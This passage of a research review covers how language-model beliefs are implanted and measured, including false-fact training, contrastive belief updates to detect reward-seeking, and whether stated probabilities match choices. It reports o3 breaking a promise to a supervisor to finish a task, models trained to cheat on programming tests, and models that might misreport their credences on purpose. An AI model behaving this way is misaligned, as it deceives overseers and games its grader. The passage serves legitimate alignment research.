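Next, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, to reward the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning its source. The belief rate rose again, but they warn that it is now harder to trust, because the training optimised almost the same thing the test measures. The model might have come to treat the fact as its own knowledge or learned to keep quiet about the prompt, and it would earn the same reward either way.

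They therefore looked inside the network with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates a network's intermediate activity into the words it makes more likely. In the original model, a false fact in tags brought up words such as "false" and "incorrect". In the trained models, it brought up such words no more than a true fact did. This is some evidence that the trained models do not secretly reject the fact, but weaker evidence that they believe it. An agent that cared only about worlds where the fact holds would have no reason to consider whether the fact is false while planning for those worlds, so the lens might not show these words for such an agent either.

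Sutradhar and Roger's results bear on the old worry that a false belief will spread to other beliefs. They measured how well each model could tell real entities from fictional ones such as Hogwarts. Models that had learned one false fact from documents lost much of this ability, while the model that takes its facts from the prompt kept most of it. The damage seems to come from the training method, and a model can act on a false fact without that damage.

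### Changing beliefs to reveal motives

The courier job kept the oracles' credences fixed and changed their goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do the reverse by changing a model's beliefs to find out what it pursues. In reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. These two motives lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

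Højmark and colleagues first trained models on documents in which one party, such as the grader, prefers a certain coding style. This did not work, because changing a model's belief about one party could also change its belief about another. For example, a model built to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that the documents attributed to EU law, because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply.

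The solution was to make the grader's preferences conflict with the users'. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer explicit loops. A second copy reads the opposite. The measure is the share of list comprehensions in the first copy's code minus the share in the second's. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

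To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, every version favoured the party it had been trained to please. When the grader was set against users, for example, the version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 percentage points. This is good evidence that the documents changed what the models believed and not just which style they liked, because a new liking for list comprehensions would have moved all three versions the same way. On the three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's weak training, which is plausible, but the method still sometimes gave the wrong answer when the right one was known.

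They then applied the method to o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, at successive stages of its training, all before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

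| How often the model broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| After reading that the grader rewards finishing | 40% | 87% |
| After reading that the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The choice of documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early model and about 68 in the late one. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on programming tests, and these also followed the grader more than the models they were trained from. The average gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

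The gap is large only if the model has absorbed the belief and is motivated to satisfy the grader, so a small gap is ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues point out that a null result on a new model might mean either that it does not seek reward or that it did not absorb the belief from the documents. A growing gap might likewise mean only that later models absorb documents better. But when the researchers set users, leadership and EU law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little during training. Better absorption should have widened those gaps too, so the model's motivation to satisfy the grader had probably grown.

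The method also assumes that the documents change nothing except the intended beliefs. The early model broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before, perhaps because all of them discuss honesty. Comparing two copies cancels this side effect only if it is equally strong in both.

### Criteria for belief in a language model

These experiments count whatever the documents produce as a false belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for counting a state inside a language model as a belief. *Accuracy* means the state generally tracks the truth where the model is in a position to know it. *Coherence* means the model's states fit together, so that it does not treat a claim and its negation as both likely. *Uniformity* means the same kind of state serves as a belief for every subject. *Use* means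 the state influences what the model does. They warn against relying on any one criterion alone.

The stored probability of erasure in Armstrong's oracle can meet the other three criteria, but it has difficulty meeting the use criterion because it cancels out of every answer. If the oracle never needs this probability for any other task, then by this standard it has at best a borderline belief that people will read its message.

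### Whether stated probabilities match choices

The simplest way to find out what a language model believes is to ask it for a probability, and researchers have begun to test whether the answers explain the model's choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a certain medical condition. In separate conversations, they asked the same models to diagnose the patient or decline to. Without assuming a particular utility function, they derived two conditions that a stated probability must meet if it is the belief behind the choice.

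First, the stated probability must reflect all the information the model has that is relevant to the choice. For example, among patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of illness, those it diagnoses as ill may turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Its diagnoses then reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model must shift towards acts that are worth more if the patient is ill.

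Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four medical tasks. The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though often by a small amount. Adding a model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% on average for the best performers, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. The second condition held strictly in nine combinations and clearly failed in one.

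Passing both tests would not settle Armstrong's dispute with V_V. Suppose a model's utility counts double if the patient is ill, and the same doubling inflates its reports, so that it reports 1/3 when its credence is 1/5. The inflated reports rank the patients in the same order as the true credences and contain the same information, so they pass whenever the true credences do. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a pass only fails to refute the report, and that a capable model could be misreporting on purpose. They also had to exclude utilities that depend directly on what the model reads about a patient, because such utilities could explain any behaviour without beliefs, and they see no observable difference between such preferences and a belief. They therefore count as belief whatever part of the model's decision-making predicts the patient's condition.

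Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one hidden number per case could explain many kinds of response from a model. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, three to get a probability in some form and the rest to get decisions. They then estimated the hidden number from some answers and used it to predict the others.

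For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other responses more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined. Weaker models were much less consistent, so this kind of coherent belief seems to have come with greater capability.

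The experiment also varied the goal while keeping the case the same. Some questions told the model to act if the probability was above 1/3, some made a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm, and some offered a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. An agent that maximises the stated payoffs should act at the same threshold, 1/3, in all three. Weaker models often did not, and tended to bet only at higher probabilities. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose choices came closest to following the payoffs in its instructions. It could combine its stated probability with whatever goal it received, as the oracle with separately stored credences did when it took on the courier job.

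The hidden number can vary within the same network. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, differences in the line of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities the models then stated. So two conversations with one model can involve different beliefs, even if the instructions and the evidence are the same.

These results still depend on how the model's reports relate to its credences, because Smolin and Wilder use the stated probabilities to fix the scale of the hidden number. Suppose again that a model secretly counts every payoff double if the event happens. It will act at a credence of 1/5, although its instructions imply a threshold of 1/3. If the doubling affects only its decisions, the model will state 1/5 and act anyway, and an observer will notice the mismatch. If the doubling also affects its reports, the model will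 state 1/3 and act, just as an honest model with a credence of 1/3 would.
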